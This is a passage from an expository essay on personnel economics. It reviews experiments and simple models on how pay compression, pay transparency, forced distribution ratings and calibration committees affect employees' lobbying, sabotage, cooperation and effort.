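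Their second experiment suggests a different motive. More than half of the liars under equal pay (51.3%) pressed the button only once, compared with 8.7% when pay followed the claims, and pressing became rarer in the second period. The 2019 version therefore treats curiosity as the likely motive there. Status can't explain the lying in that experiment, because each worker learned only his or her own pay and the organization's total, so an inflated claim could not impress anyone else. A third of the workers still inflated their claims. Status may explain some of the persistent lying in front of a manager, but the two experiments don't show how much.

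Employees in offices also have a more ordinary motive, because their supervisors usually control more than pay. The graduates in Chinese townships, for example, courted their evaluators to get a permanent post. If an organization equalizes wages but leaves promotion, assignments and training to the same supervisor, employees may compete harder for those rewards.

### Sabotage between colleagues

Employees who are judged against each other can also get ahead by holding a colleague back. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, the economist Edward Lazear (1989) questioned personnel managers' claim that compressed pay keeps workers on good terms, since better workers may resent earning no more than the rest. But he argued that where rewards depend on comparisons between workers, smaller pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, so some compression is efficient among the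 workers being compared.

Suppose two colleagues compete for a bonus that goes to whoever produces more. A larger bonus gives each of them more reason to work, but also more reason to withhold a file or a customer's message from the other. The earlier model of effort and lobbying extends to this case. Let B be the value to a worker of a one-unit lead over the colleague, and m the ease of sabotage. With the same costs as before, each worker chooses effort B and sabotage mB. If each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of the colleague's output, the surplus per worker is B − mB − B²/2 − mB²/2, which peaks at B = (1 − m)/(1 + m).

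At m = 0.25, the best incentive strength B is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for equally easy lobbying. The best B is lower for sabotage because it destroys a colleague's work as well as wasting the saboteur's time, whereas lobbying only wastes the lobbyist's time. At m = 1, where wrecking a colleague's work is as easy as doing one's own, the best B is zero and the firm should pay both workers the same. Pay compression is therefore more valuable in a team whose members depend on one another than among salespeople with separate territories.

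Corgnet and colleagues note that laboratory experiments by Harbring and Irlenbusch, among others, support the prediction that narrower pay gaps between winners and losers reduce sabotage. They also describe an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) in which workers prepared letters and envelopes. When a supervisor judged the output, workers produced more in a contest than on piece rates. When colleagues helped judge it, they under-reported each other's work, and workers produced less in the contest than on piece rates.

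In the theoretical paper *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, team members sabotage their teammates for another reason, to get the owner to choose a reward structure that suits them better. This motive disappears if the owner commits in advance to paying everyone identically, even when members differ in ability and contribute different amounts.

### Resentment of unequal pay

A firm may also compress pay because unequal pay offends people. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) ran a month-long field experiment with manufacturing workers in India. They randomly assigned each production unit either the same daily wage for all members or higher wages for members who had ranked higher on output at the start. They could then compare workers on identical wages whose teammates earned either the same or different amounts.

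Where workers could not easily see how much their colleagues produced, unequal pay lowered output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. It also made workers worse at cooperating when cooperation would have earned them money. In an earlier working paper, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2016) estimated smaller effects, 0.24 standard deviations for output and 12% for attendance, and found that the damage grew in later weeks. Where workers could clearly see that some colleagues produced more, pay gaps had no discernible effect on output, attendance or cooperation.

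In a short research summary, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2015) also reported that effort fell further when a worker's higher-paid colleagues were only slightly more productive. They suggest this may explain why workers accept piece rates, which produce unequal earnings for reasons everyone can check, while firms that pay flat wages often compress pay.

Lobbying played no part in these results, because wages were based on output that the researchers had measured beforehand, and no supervisor's opinion could change them. Firms therefore have at least two reasons to compress pay, and both tend to apply to the same jobs. When a job's output is hard to see, the firm needs a supervisor's opinion, employees gain by courting the supervisor, and colleagues are likely to find a pay gap unjustified. An observer who finds flat pay in such an office can't tell which problem the firm was solving.

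Given the Indian result, discretionary pay probably did less damage to morale in the American laboratory experiment than it would in a workplace, because the students could not see one another's pay, or at least had no ongoing colleagues to compare it with. This biases the experiment in favour of discretion, while the students' limited opportunities to slack off bias it in favour of equal pay.

### Pay that everyone can look up

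Public universities in the United States have provided something close to a natural experiment in what happens when colleagues learn each other's pay. Their staff salaries had long been legally public but were hard to obtain until websites began listing them by name, in one state after another, from 2007 onwards. In *The influence of pay transparency on (gender) inequity, inequality, and the performance-basis*, Obloj and Zenger (2022) linked the salaries of about 100,000 academics in eight states between 1997 and 2017 to their publications, books, grants, patents and awards. They then compared changes in pay in states where a website had appeared with changes in states where none had yet.

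The variance of pay within departments fell by nearly 20%. Obloj and Zenger also calculated what each academic would earn given their record, rank, field and university, and compared that figure with actual pay. The variance of the differences fell by 11%, so pay followed measured performance more consistently. The pay gap between men and women with similar records narrowed by between 2 and 5.9 percentage points, depending on the method. But universities also paid less for each publication, grant or promotion than before.

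The part of a salary that an academic's record doesn't explain may reflect skilful negotiation or a dean's favouritism, and both are harder to defend once salaries are published. It may equally reflect good teaching or committee work that the researchers didn't measure. The narrowing gender gap suggests that some of the unexplained pay that disappeared was unjustified, but it doesn't show how much came from lobbying. Few states adopted the websites, and they did so at different times, so other changes in those states could account for part of the effect. The researchers therefore tested the gender gap result in several ways, and it held up.

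Obloj and Zenger cite work by Alexandre Mas and several other groups that also found employers made pay more equal after disclosure. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson attribute this to bargaining. Employers become reluctant to give one person a raise that colleagues can see, because they expect the colleagues to ask for the same. Gartenberg and Wulf found that, in firms spread over a wide area, transparency weakened the link between division managers' pay and their divisions' results.

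Many private employers resist disclosure. In a survey that Obloj and Zenger quote, 41% of American employers discouraged staff from discussing pay and 25% forbade it, usually on the ground that openness makes it harder to reward and attract talented people. This is Lazear's worry about better workers, and neither experiment on equal pay can test it, because the students had no other employer to go to. The departures from Houston Oil and Minerals after Tenneco's takeover support this worry, but they come from a single firm, whose geologists and managers had skills that rival oil companies wanted. The Indian factory workers, by contrast, stayed away from work when their pay was unequal.

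## Forced distributions

A forced distribution sets a quota for each rating, which guarantees the differences between employees' rewards that pay compression shrinks. The best-known example is General Electric, where chief executive Jack Welch promoted a "vitality curve". Every year each supervisor had to name the best 20% of the team and the worst 10%, leaving 70% in between. Ford's split was 10/80/10. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege explain in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (2021) that the top group gets high bonuses, while the bottom group gets none and can lose their jobs if their ratings stay low.

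By one 2001 estimate, a quarter of the Fortune 500 tied part of their employees' rewards to comparisons of this kind. Berger's doctoral thesis, *Compensation, Performance and Selection* (2011), lists Cisco, Intel, Hewlett Packard and Microsoft among them. Some firms dropped their curves after employees sued over unfair treatment. In 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had abandoned "stack ranking", another name for the practice.

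### The faults it is meant to correct

Supervisors who can rate as they like tend to rate too generously (leniency) and to distinguish too little between employees (centrality). Berger quotes Bretz and colleagues, who wrote in 1992 that companies with five rating levels generally used only three, and that 60 to 70% of employees were commonly rated in the top two levels.

Berger gives several reasons for this. Supervisors dislike delivering bad news and worry about envy in the team. A supervisor who is unsure how well someone has worked may prefer overpaying one person to underpaying another. Supervisors may also hope that high ratings will make them look like good leaders. They are usually salaried employees, so a generous bonus costs them nothing.

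Employees have little reason to work for a good rating they will get anyway. In the earlier model, the contract may set a high incentive strength, b, but a supervisor's leniency lowers it, and a forced distribution raises it again. A forced distribution also protects employees from a firm that would save money by calling good work mediocre. Because the number of top ratings is fixed, the firm pays out the same total whoever gets them, so it gains nothing by underrating employees.

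### Why lobbying still pays

A forced distribution fixes how many top ratings a supervisor gives but not who gets them. Suppose an employee's pay is a fixed salary plus b times the gap between their score and the average score of their group of n workers, including them. One more unit of influence raises the employee's score by 1 and the group's average by 1/n, so pay rises by b(1 − 1/n).

With the same costs as before, an employee in a group of n chooses influence kb(1 − 1/n), where k is the ease of influence. For b = 0.5 and k = 1, influence is 0.5 when pay depends only on the employee's own score, 0.45 in a group of ten and 0.33 in a group of three. Effort falls in the same proportion, so a firm that wanted to restore it would have to raise b (to about 0.56 in a group of ten), which would also return influence to its old level.

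If all ten workers lobby equally, every score and the average rise by 0.45, so the gaps between scores don't change and everyone earns what they would have earned if nobody had lobbied. Lobbying still leaves each worker 0.10 worse off. A worker who stopped alone would save that 0.10 but lose 0.20 in pay, so no one gains by doing so. The firm can't detect the lobbying from its wage bill, which is the same either way.

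In practice, forced distributions tie pay to an employee's rating category, not to the size of the performance gap between employees, so lobbying is concentrated near the cutoffs. Under General Electric's split, the top two people in a team of ten get the highest rating. The third-best may only need the supervisor to like them slightly more than the second-best to get that rating, while the fifth-best has little to gain from a small favour.

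However, a quota for top ratings could make supervisors harder to sway, which in the model means a lower k. If a supervisor rewards a flatterer under a quota, somebody else loses a top rating and may complain. But when two employees are almost equally good, the quota creates a decision that matters far more to them than to the firm, and Milgrom would limit discretion over such decisions.

If k stays the same, a curve can raise output a lot without raising the surplus. In the earlier model with k = 1, suppose lenient ratings have reduced b to 0.2, so effort is 0.2 and the surplus is 0.16. A curve that raises b to 0.5 raises the surplus to its maximum of 0.25. A curve that raises b to 0.8 quadruples both effort and influence, and the surplus is again 0.16. Someone who measured only output would wrongly prefer the second curve.

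### The quota in a small team

A quota is also accurate only if every team contains its share of good and bad workers. Suppose a company randomly assigns people to teams of ten, and each supervisor must give one person a low rating. The chance that a team has nobody from the company's worst 10% is 0.9^10, or about 35%, but its supervisor must still give someone a low rating. The team has a 39% chance of having exactly one such worker and a 26% chance of having two or more, in which case at least one of them avoids the low rating.

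Managers who must give the top rating to two people in every team of ten will also often misrate someone, because a random team of ten has only about a 30% chance of containing exactly two of the company's best 20%.

A larger group largely solves this. Among fifty people, the chance of finding none from the worst tenth is about 0.5%. But no single supervisor knows fifty people's work well, so several supervisors have to agree on a common ranking, which is one job firms give to calibration committees. Small teams also make ratings hard to compare across teams, because the weakest member of an excellent team gets the bottom rating and an average worker in a poor team may get the top one.

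### A laboratory test on individual work

*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) found that forced distribution raised productivity by about 6 to 12%. Berger's thesis gives the details in an earlier version of the study.

The main experiment had 256 participants in groups of four, with one supervisor and three workers. The workers counted how often the number 7 appeared in blocks of random numbers, earning two points for a correct count and losing half a point for a wrong one. To simulate the appeal of not working, workers could also press a button that locked their screen for 20 seconds and paid them 25 cents. After each 2.5-minute round, the supervisor saw each worker's output and rated them from 1, the best, to 5. Workers rated 1 received a €10 bonus, and those rated 5 received none. Supervisors earned 30 cents for every point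 their workers scored, and the bonuses cost them nothing.

Half of the supervisors rated as they pleased. The others had to give one worker a 1 or a 2, another a 3, and the last a 4 or a 5.

The free raters behaved much like supervisors in firms, giving a 1 or a 2 in 82% of cases. About 60% of the workers who came last in their group got one of those ratings, while under the curve 88% of workers in last place got a 4 or a 5. Berger estimates that a worker who scored five more points and so rose from last place to first gained about €6.20 under the curve and about €2.35 under free ratings.

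Groups under the curve produced 5.6% more over the first eight rounds. The difference grew to 8.8% among the groups that kept the same rules for another eight rounds. Workers did not make noticeably more mistakes. The curve also cost less, because it capped a group's bonuses at €17.50 a round, while the bonuses for the free raters' 1s and 2s alone averaged at least €18.45.

Berger found that workers who got a 1, the top rating, without being the best in their group produced less in the next round than similar workers who got a 2 or a 3. If generous ratings made workers grateful and so more willing to work, we would expect the opposite. Supervisors could also get some of the benefit of a forced distribution without the rule. Groups whose best and worst ratings were one step apart produced about 4.4 points more in the next round than groups whose members all got the same rating. Supervisors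 who were free to choose their ratings still gave all three workers the same one in a quarter of rounds. The supervisors who gave the highest ratings were the ones who would give up their own money to benefit someone else in a separate test of how people divide money with strangers.

In another version, each supervisor paid half of the bonuses out of an allowance. The curve's advantage rose to about 12%, and part of it came from the last round. Workers under free ratings seem to have expected supervisors to keep the money once no rounds remained, and their groups pressed the timeout button more than five times in that round. Under the curve somebody had to get a good bonus, so workers had no reason to give up. The advantage faded when the experiment unexpectedly continued for eight more rounds, partly because the workers under free ratings started working harder again.

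Berger and his colleagues grouped workers of similar ability, so everyone had a real chance of coming first. Few offices are so evenly matched. If one person is clearly the best, the others may stop trying, and the best person can then relax too. Elsewhere in the thesis, Berger examines this in the top German handball league, using betting odds to measure how unequal two teams were and two-minute suspensions to measure how hard they defended. Unequal matches had fewer suspensions because the favourites eased off, while the underdogs played as hard as ever. Handball is very different from office work, but the result gives some reason to expect a smaller gain from a forced distribution in a team of mixed ability.

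### Workers who are used to free ratings

A firm that adopts a curve usually has staff who are used to generous ratings. Berger and his colleagues also tested this situation, by switching some groups from free ratings to the curve after eight rounds. Output rose by about five points in the first two rounds after the switch, then fell to two or three points below that of groups that had kept free ratings. Over all eight rounds after the switch, the curve made no detectable difference.

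These groups also produced less than groups that had worked under the curve from the start, and they pressed the timeout button more often. The difference in output could fairly easily be chance, but the timeout finding is much firmer. Berger's explanation is that workers compared the new ratings with the old ones and felt the change as a loss. In a questionnaire, they described their supervisors as fairer before the curve than under it.

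Dropping a curve had a better effect. Groups that moved from the curve to free ratings produced about 7% more than groups that had never had one, although the evidence is again weak. Workers may have been pleased with their better ratings. Supervisors also continued, to some extent, to distinguish between workers as they had under the curve. If the result holds in firms, a temporary curve might teach supervisors to rate honestly, but the comparison had only 16 groups on each side and the experiment lasted one afternoon.

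### Sabotage

Lazear's prediction that bigger prizes for beating colleagues encourage sabotage applies to forced distributions. Berger and his colleagues tested it by giving workers a button that blocked a colleague's screen for 20 seconds. The saboteur lost three seconds by pressing it, and the victim did not learn who had done it.

Workers under the curve used the button about eight times per group in each round, twice as often as workers with free ratings. Group output was 33.3 points under the curve, 18 points lower than under free ratings. Lost working time explains most of the gap. Eight blocks took up 184 of a group's 450 seconds of working time, and four took up 92, so groups under the curve had about 26% less time to work. Their output was 35% lower, and discouragement or distraction could explain the smaller remaining part.

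The experiment shows what competition for ratings can lead to when nothing restrains it. Few jobs make sabotage this easy and anonymous, so an ordinary office would probably see less of it. But employees also have milder methods that are nearly as hard to detect. In Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm's experiment with letters and envelopes, people under-reported their colleagues' work. Employees could do the same at a company that combines a curve with peer reviews.

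### Teamwork and shared knowledge

Employees can also harm one another by not helping. Loberg and colleagues ran three experiments at a German university, each with 20 teams of three employees and a supervisor. In each of ten rounds, the supervisor divided a fixed sum among the employees. Half of the supervisors could divide it as they wished. The others had to give two thirds to one employee, one third to another and nothing to the last.

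In two of the experiments, employees sorted playing cards into sequences by rank, suit and the colour of the back, either working alone on a pile each or working through three piles together. In the last experiment, employees estimated figures such as the population of Brazil in 2016. Each knew some facts that the others didn't. One knew that Brazil had 112 million more people than Egypt, another how Egypt compared with Spain, and another how Germany compared with Spain. Everyone knew Germany's population. They could work out the answer exactly by pooling what they knew in a chatroom that the supervisor could not see.

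| Average per round | Free division | Forced division | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one pile, working alone | 313.9 s | 273.9 s | 0.006 |
| Time for three piles, as a team | 395.2 s | 471.6 s | 0.040 |
| Error in estimates | 8.1% | 20.6% | 0.010 |
| Words each employee wrote in the chatroom | 62.9 | 40.5 | 0.007 |
| Statements relevant to the task | 8.2 | 5.2 | 0.005 |
| Informal statements | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.438 |

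The forced distribution made people working alone about 13% faster and teams about 19% slower. In the chatroom, employees shared less useful information but chatted almost as much as before. The p values treat each team as a single observation, which is a cautious approach. The result for teams sorting cards is the least certain.

The total bonus was the same under both rules, so supervisors could not be lenient to the whole team. Those free to divide the money as they chose often split it equally. When the team sorted cards together, 58% of the awards were exactly a third of the money, and in the estimating task 70% were. An equal split was reasonable for the card-sorting teams, because supervisors had a time for the team but not for each member. The forced division made them pick a winner and a loser based on little more than an impression.

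Employees who worked in teams also rated the forced division as less fair, while those who worked alone showed no clear difference. The same pair of averages (4.04 and 3.22 out of 5) is published for both team experiments, so one pair may be a copying error. Loberg and colleagues saw no open sabotage in the card-sorting teams, who sat in one room with the supervisor watching. They conclude that a forced distribution can damage teamwork without anyone doing something a manager could punish.

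The forced division was harsher than most company curves, because one person in three got nothing in each round. Loberg and colleagues acknowledge that a milder split would probably have smaller effects in both directions. But a real rating covers months of work and can affect a career, which might make the effects larger.

Sinnemann, Brkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Right Way*, found the opposite in groups that had to come up with ideas and choose among them. Groups under forced ratings did better at both. Videos of the sessions showed less free riding, more speaking time and more interruptions. Nüesch took part in both studies, so a difference between rival research groups is unlikely to explain the conflict. The difference between the tasks may explain it. In a discussion, employees contribute by talking, and everyone present can see who talks. In the estimating task, an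 employee who shared a fact helped rivals reach a better answer, and the supervisor never found out who had shared it.

### Does anyone measure the lobbying?

None of these experiments measures lobbying. Berger's participants could not communicate at all, and Loberg's employees could not speak to their supervisor. Both studies therefore show how a forced distribution affects effort and cooperation when employees can hardly lobby the person who rates them. Berger's supervisors also saw an exact count of each worker's output, so they had less need to rely on their own judgment.

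The nearest thing to a measure comes from *Forced Rating Systems from Employee and Supervisor Perspectives* (2021), a laboratory experiment in which employees did creative work and supervisors had to use their judgement to rate it, either freely or according to a fixed distribution. The researchers found no difference in effort or performance between the two systems. Employees under forced ratings had more stress, on both questionnaires and biological markers, and stress weakened the link between their effort and the creativity of their work.

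Ratings also became less informative. Under the forced distribution, the actual creativity of the work explained less of the supervisors' ratings, while eloquent writing and "strategic gaming behavior" explained more. Plausibly, supervisors who could not tell which of two pieces was more creative still had to rank them, so they relied on whatever differences they could see. Without a quota, they could have given both the same rating, which would have understated the difference between the pieces but reflected their judgment more honestly.

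In the experiment, gaming counted for more in the rating under the curve, which is a rise in k in the model. The experiment does not show that employees gamed more, and gaming the rating is not quite the same as courting the supervisor. If the curve has the same effect on ratings in offices, it makes lobbying more rewarding in the jobs where supervisors have the least information about performance, such as those of the township clerks in China, whose work had no numerical measure.

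### Evidence from companies

There is little field evidence on forced distributions, and Berger gives two reasons. Companies usually change their rating systems for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers also need an objective measure of performance, but departments that have one, such as sales, rarely use forced distributions, because their ratings already differ enough.

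Several studies that Berger cites looked at companies where supervisors could rate freely, and found some indication that performance was lower after supervisors had given everyone similar ratings. This fits the laboratory result for individual work, but the similar ratings may not have caused the lower performance, because supervisors may rate differently in teams that are already in decline.

Pull and Glökler (2020) studied how forced distributions affect employees' cooperativeness in the field, and they warn companies that these systems may reduce it. This agrees with Loberg's findings on teams. Schleicher and colleagues, also cited by Berger, found that raters considered decisions under a forced distribution harder and less fair, and the supervisors in Berger's own experiment said much the same.

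### Dismissing the bottom group every year

Some companies use the curve to decide whom to dismiss. Scullen and colleagues (2005) simulated this policy and, according to Berger, found that it improved performance in the short run, as weak performers left, but by less and less over time.

A simple calculation shows why the gain fades. Suppose that a company can measure ability perfectly on a scale from 0 to 100, and that its applicants and initial staff are both spread evenly over the scale, so each group averages 50. Each year the company dismisses its worst tenth and hires replacements at random. The staff's average ability rises by 4.5 points in the first year, 3.7 in the second and 3.1 in the third. By the tenth year it rises by only 1.2 points, and some of the people dismissed have abilities as high as 52, above the average of their replacements.

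The calculation leaves out the cost of hiring and training and assumes that the ratings are accurate. Supervisors' errors would shrink the gains from the start. Lobbying would also shrink them, because an employee who expects to lose the job has the most reason to seek the supervisor's favor, and each weak employee who succeeds pushes a better one into the bottom group.

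## Calibration committees

In many firms, supervisors give the first rating and a calibration committee then compares ratings across teams. *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2024) cites a 2011 survey in which 54% of large American companies with a formal evaluation process said they had this kind of group review.

### From the first rating to the final one

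Supervisors apply different standards, so the same work may get a 3 out of 5 from one and a 5 from another, and the higher rating may bring a bigger bonus or a promotion. Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, studied how committees dealt with these differences in the internal audit department of a large multinational company.

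The researchers describe the process in an article in the magazine Strategic Finance. Supervisors first rated their own staff. The company grouped similar employees into bonus pools, and a separate committee reviewed each pool. Most committee members were managers one level above the supervisors. Each committee first agreed on what kind of work deserved each rating, then raised or lowered the ratings that did not fit. The supervisors could then tell the employees the result.

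A calibration committee has every supervisor's ratings, which individual supervisors don't see, but it has seen little of the work that supervisors observe directly. When the committee changes a rating, it also tells the supervisor that their standard was too generous or too strict.

### What one company's committees changed

The records covered more than 1,300 ratings that 110 supervisors gave to over 680 employees over three years. Twelve committees reviewed the ratings, lowering about 20% of them and raising about 5%. The cuts were larger than the increases. If each change had been one point, the average rating would have dropped by 0.15.

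The committees mostly lowered ratings from supervisors who rated above the average and raised ratings from those who rated below it, which made final ratings more consistent across supervisors and less lenient overall. They were less likely to change the rating of an employee who was further below them in the hierarchy. This was sensible, because the supervisor's information advantage over the committee was greatest for those employees.

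However, the ratings also bunched together. For example, if ten employees start with two 5s, five 4s and three 3s, and the committee cuts both 5s to 4s, the average falls from 3.9 to 3.7, but the two best employees now have the same rating as the next five. Karen Sedatole, one of the researchers, told Emory Business in *Performance ratings* (2018) that the bunching had surprised them, and that a firm could lose strong performers who see everyone else get the same rating.

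In the earlier model, lowering everyone's rating by the same amount works like lowering the fixed salary, so it saves money without changing the incentive strength, b. Bunching the ratings together can reduce b, because employees then gain less from doing better work. But some bunching is harmless, because part of the original spread came from supervisors' different standards, and removing only those differences would also narrow it. To measure how much real information the committees destroyed, a researcher would need to know how well the auditors had actually worked, and the main evidence of that was the supervisors' opinions.

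The researchers also surveyed the employees. A University of Missouri press release, *Employee performance evaluations can be improved with calibration committees* (2018), reports that employees considered the process fair. According to a more precise account in Strategic Finance, higher-performing employees generally thought the system fair, while lower-performing ones thought it unfair and believed there was favouritism. The company took this as evidence that the system was working, but people who do well under a rating system tend to approve of it whether or not it is accurate.

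### What supervisors did the following year

Demeré and colleagues also report, in the Harvard Business Review article *Why Managers Shouldn’t Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews*, that when a committee raised an employee's rating, the supervisor gave that employee a correspondingly higher rating the next year. When the committee cut a rating, the supervisor also gave a lower one the next year, but lowered it by less than the committee had.

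The researchers interpret this as learning. Supervisors do seem to have learned what the committee expected, but those expectations were not necessarily accurate. Supervisors may have responded less to cuts because they still believed the employee deserved more, or because they found it easier to pass on good news.

Supervisors may also rate differently because they know a committee will review their ratings. Patterson tested this in an online experiment for a University of Waterloo thesis, *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*. Supervisors who expected a review by a committee of their peers tended to be more lenient, especially towards low performers. Guidance on how ratings should be distributed weakened this effect. One plausible reason is that supervisors who expect the committee to lower their ratings start higher to compensate.

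This complicates the result from the audit department. Demeré and colleagues compared each rating before and after the committee met, but the supervisors knew it would meet. If some of them padded their ratings in advance, some of the leniency the committees removed was there because supervisors expected them to meet. Measuring the net effect would require a comparison with similar departments that had no committee.

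### The real gap between two teams

A committee that sees one team averaging well above another has to decide whether the team is better or its supervisor is more generous. Suppose two teams of equal size truly average 4.0 and 3.6, and one supervisor rates everyone 0.2 too high. The committee suspects bias and equalizes the team averages.

| | Stronger team | Weaker team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
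| True average | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratings if the stronger team's supervisor is generous | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ratings if the weaker team's supervisor is generous | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| After the committee equalizes the averages | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

Equalizing removes the bias of 0.2, but it also removes the real gap of 0.4. The original ratings misstated the gap by 0.2, whichever supervisor was generous, and the committee's ratings misstate it by 0.4. Members of the stronger team are now rated 0.1 too low on average, and members of the weaker team 0.3 too high.

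Equalizing improves the ratings only if the supervisors differ in generosity by more than the teams differ in performance. If the stronger team's supervisor had been 0.6 too generous, the original ratings would have misstated the gap by 0.6, and equalizing would have reduced the error to 0.4. Such large differences in generosity may be common. The University of Missouri release cites earlier research estimating that differences in performance explain only about 20% of the variation in ratings.

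Real gaps between teams are common too, because teams are small. If individual performance has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a company assigns people to teams of six at random, the true averages of two teams will differ by 0.4 points or more about a third of the time. A company that puts its best people together will have larger gaps.

When ratings are whole numbers, a committee that wants to lower a five-person team's average by 0.2 has to take a full point from one employee instead of 0.2 from each. That employee may be the one whom the supervisor defends least well.

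The committees in the audit department left three quarters of the ratings unchanged, so they did not equalize team averages. But to do better than a mechanical correction, a committee needs evidence that does not come from the supervisor. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) describes a firm with plenty of such evidence. The firm sells auditing, tax advice and consulting, and its employees work on several projects a year. The leader of each project rates them, and the firm estimates that about half the time this leader is not their supervisor. The committee can also look at overtime and hours billed to clients, and some members have worked with the employee. If a team's project ratings are as high as its supervisor's ratings, it is probably a good team.

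Discussion can also add errors. Lillis, Malina and Mundy drew on 38 interviews for *The Role of Subjectivity in Mitigating Incentive Contracting Risks*. Ockenfels and colleagues report that the study found calibration helped to rank employees and reduce errors in three of the four companies, but that the process could introduce biases. They also cite a laboratory study by Mengel (2021) in which open deliberation in committees introduced a gender bias. So committees make standards more consistent, but whether they make the final ratings more accurate depends on what else the members know.

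### Lobbying by supervisors

Calibration is meant to make ratings harder to sway. Suppose that a committee in the earlier model cancels some of employees' rating points. If it cancels the same share of points from work and from lobbying, employees do proportionally less of both, and the firm could have had the same result by lowering b. The committee helps only if it cancels a larger share of the points from lobbying. If it cancels half of those and none of the points from work, an employee with k = 1 does half as much lobbying as work, and the best surplus the firm can reach rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If it also cancels a fifth of the points from work, the best surplus is 0.36.

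A calibration committee has to find out which ratings are deserved, often by asking the supervisor who gave them. But the motives that make supervisors lenient also give them reason to defend a high rating.

Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, studied committees in which supervisors help review their own employees' ratings. The company wants consistent ratings, but supervisors also want adjustments that benefit themselves. The researchers found that supervisors' incentives helped predict whose employees gained or lost from the process. They warn companies against overestimating the accuracy of calibrated ratings when making decisions such as promotions.

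The same three researchers published *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process* in *Human Resource Management* in 2025. It uses company records, surveys and demographic data on 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one company. The 2019 paper is so close to it in subject and wording that it is probably an earlier version, and the two should count as one piece of evidence.

According to the 2025 article, supervisors chose strategically what to tell the committee, and so shared less information. A supervisor who knows that an employee missed a deadline has little to gain by mentioning it to people who might cut the rating. This resembles the loss of information in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, except that here the supervisors slant the facts.

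Bol and colleagues also found that some supervisors could avoid scrutiny and defend their ratings more easily than others, perhaps because of experience, seniority or skill in argument. The committee changed fewer of these supervisors' ratings, and their employees got higher ratings even after the researchers adjusted for performance. Two people who do equally good work can therefore get different ratings because one has a supervisor who is better able to defend the rating.

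Calibration may therefore give employees another reason to court their supervisor, whose support in the committee now matters as well as the first rating. Employees who know the committee's members may court them too. None of these studies measured whether employees lobbied more or less under a committee. There is better evidence that supervisors lobby, but it comes from one company and is inferred from patterns in the ratings, because nobody could observe the supervisors' motives directly.

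Who sits on the committee probably matters. In the audit department, most members were a level above the supervisors who had given the ratings, so they had less personal stake in the result. Supervisors who review one another's ratings can trade favours by approving each other's generous ratings.

### Penalties for generous supervisors

A firm can also penalize supervisors for inflating ratings. Grabner and colleagues examined whether the committee at the professional service firm they studied did this, using 1,796 yearly observations of 952 supervisors from 2010 to 2012.

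The committees at this firm meet office by office and discuss the junior staff first, with each supervisor arguing for their own subordinates' ratings. Once the committee has settled those ratings, the supervisors leave the room and the remaining managers evaluate the supervisors. By then, these managers have heard each supervisor's arguments and know which proposed ratings the committee rejected.

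Here too, the committee lowered ratings far more often than it raised them. In 23% of the yearly records that show adjustments, it only lowered a supervisor's ratings, and in 4% it only raised them. Employees whose ratings the committee lowered had an average initial rating of 4.05, compared with 3.60 for those whose ratings it left unchanged.

Supervisors were later rated 0.081 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than otherwise similar supervisors if the committee had cut the ratings they gave by more than the average. The researchers calculate that this made them 13% more likely to receive a rating of 3 or below. The penalty had no separate effect on promotion, but a lower rating reduced the chance of promotion.

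The committee seems to have punished selective reporting more heavily. The firm encouraged but did not require supervisors to submit their initial ratings before the meeting, so a supervisor could submit ratings for only the best people and withhold the rest. Supervisors who did this received ratings 0.227 points lower. This estimate is shaky because only 471 of the yearly records include this information, and only about 28 of those (6%) involved the tactic.

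Supervisors may also benefit from inflating ratings. A supervisor's own rating rose by 0.076 for each extra point in the team's average final rating. If these estimates are causal, a supervisor who inflates the team's average by half a point gains 0.038 if the committee lets it pass and loses 0.081 if the committee corrects it. The supervisor therefore gains on average when the chance of correction is below about a third, even before counting the team's goodwill.

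Grabner and colleagues argue that the firm could not remove the temptation by promising to ignore subordinates' ratings when it evaluates the supervisor, because nobody would believe the promise. If supervisors did believe it, they would rate honestly, and the ratings would then be too useful for the firm to ignore.

The committee rewarded supervisors who distinguished between their subordinates. Grabner and colleagues compared supervisors by how much their ratings varied, and found that those three quarters of the way up the range were about 28% more likely to be promoted than those a quarter of the way up. They consider this variation hard to fake because it requires using the whole scale and giving some people low ratings. But the supervisors at the lower point had given everyone the same rating, and a supervisor with two subordinates could match those at the upper point by giving one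 a 3 and the other a 4. An ambitious supervisor could easily do that without knowing which of them was better.

Supervisors at the firm had only about three subordinates on average, so some must have had only good ones by chance. Yet a partner told the researchers that "it is striking when a supervisor only has good subordinates". If the committee treats a team of good subordinates as a sign of leniency, it penalizes an honest supervisor, who may learn to mark someone down the next year.

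Grabner and colleagues report that supervisors whose ratings the committee had cut substantially were about 50% less likely to have them cut again the next year. They take this as a sign that the discipline worked, though they say three years of data are too few to study learning properly. Supervisors picked out for an unusually bad year would probably have looked better the next year anyway. Supervisors who rated staff generously also received lower ratings themselves, but this may be because supervisors who misjudge staff are worse at other parts of the job. The researchers did adjust for project ratings, revenue, overtime and the previous year's rating, and the partners they interviewed confirmed that the committee disciplined supervisors for generous ratings.

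### Whether employees work harder

None of these company studies measured whether calibration committees made employees work harder. Ockenfels and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had compared one rater with several and measured the effect on employees' output, so they ran one at the University of Cologne with 200 participants.

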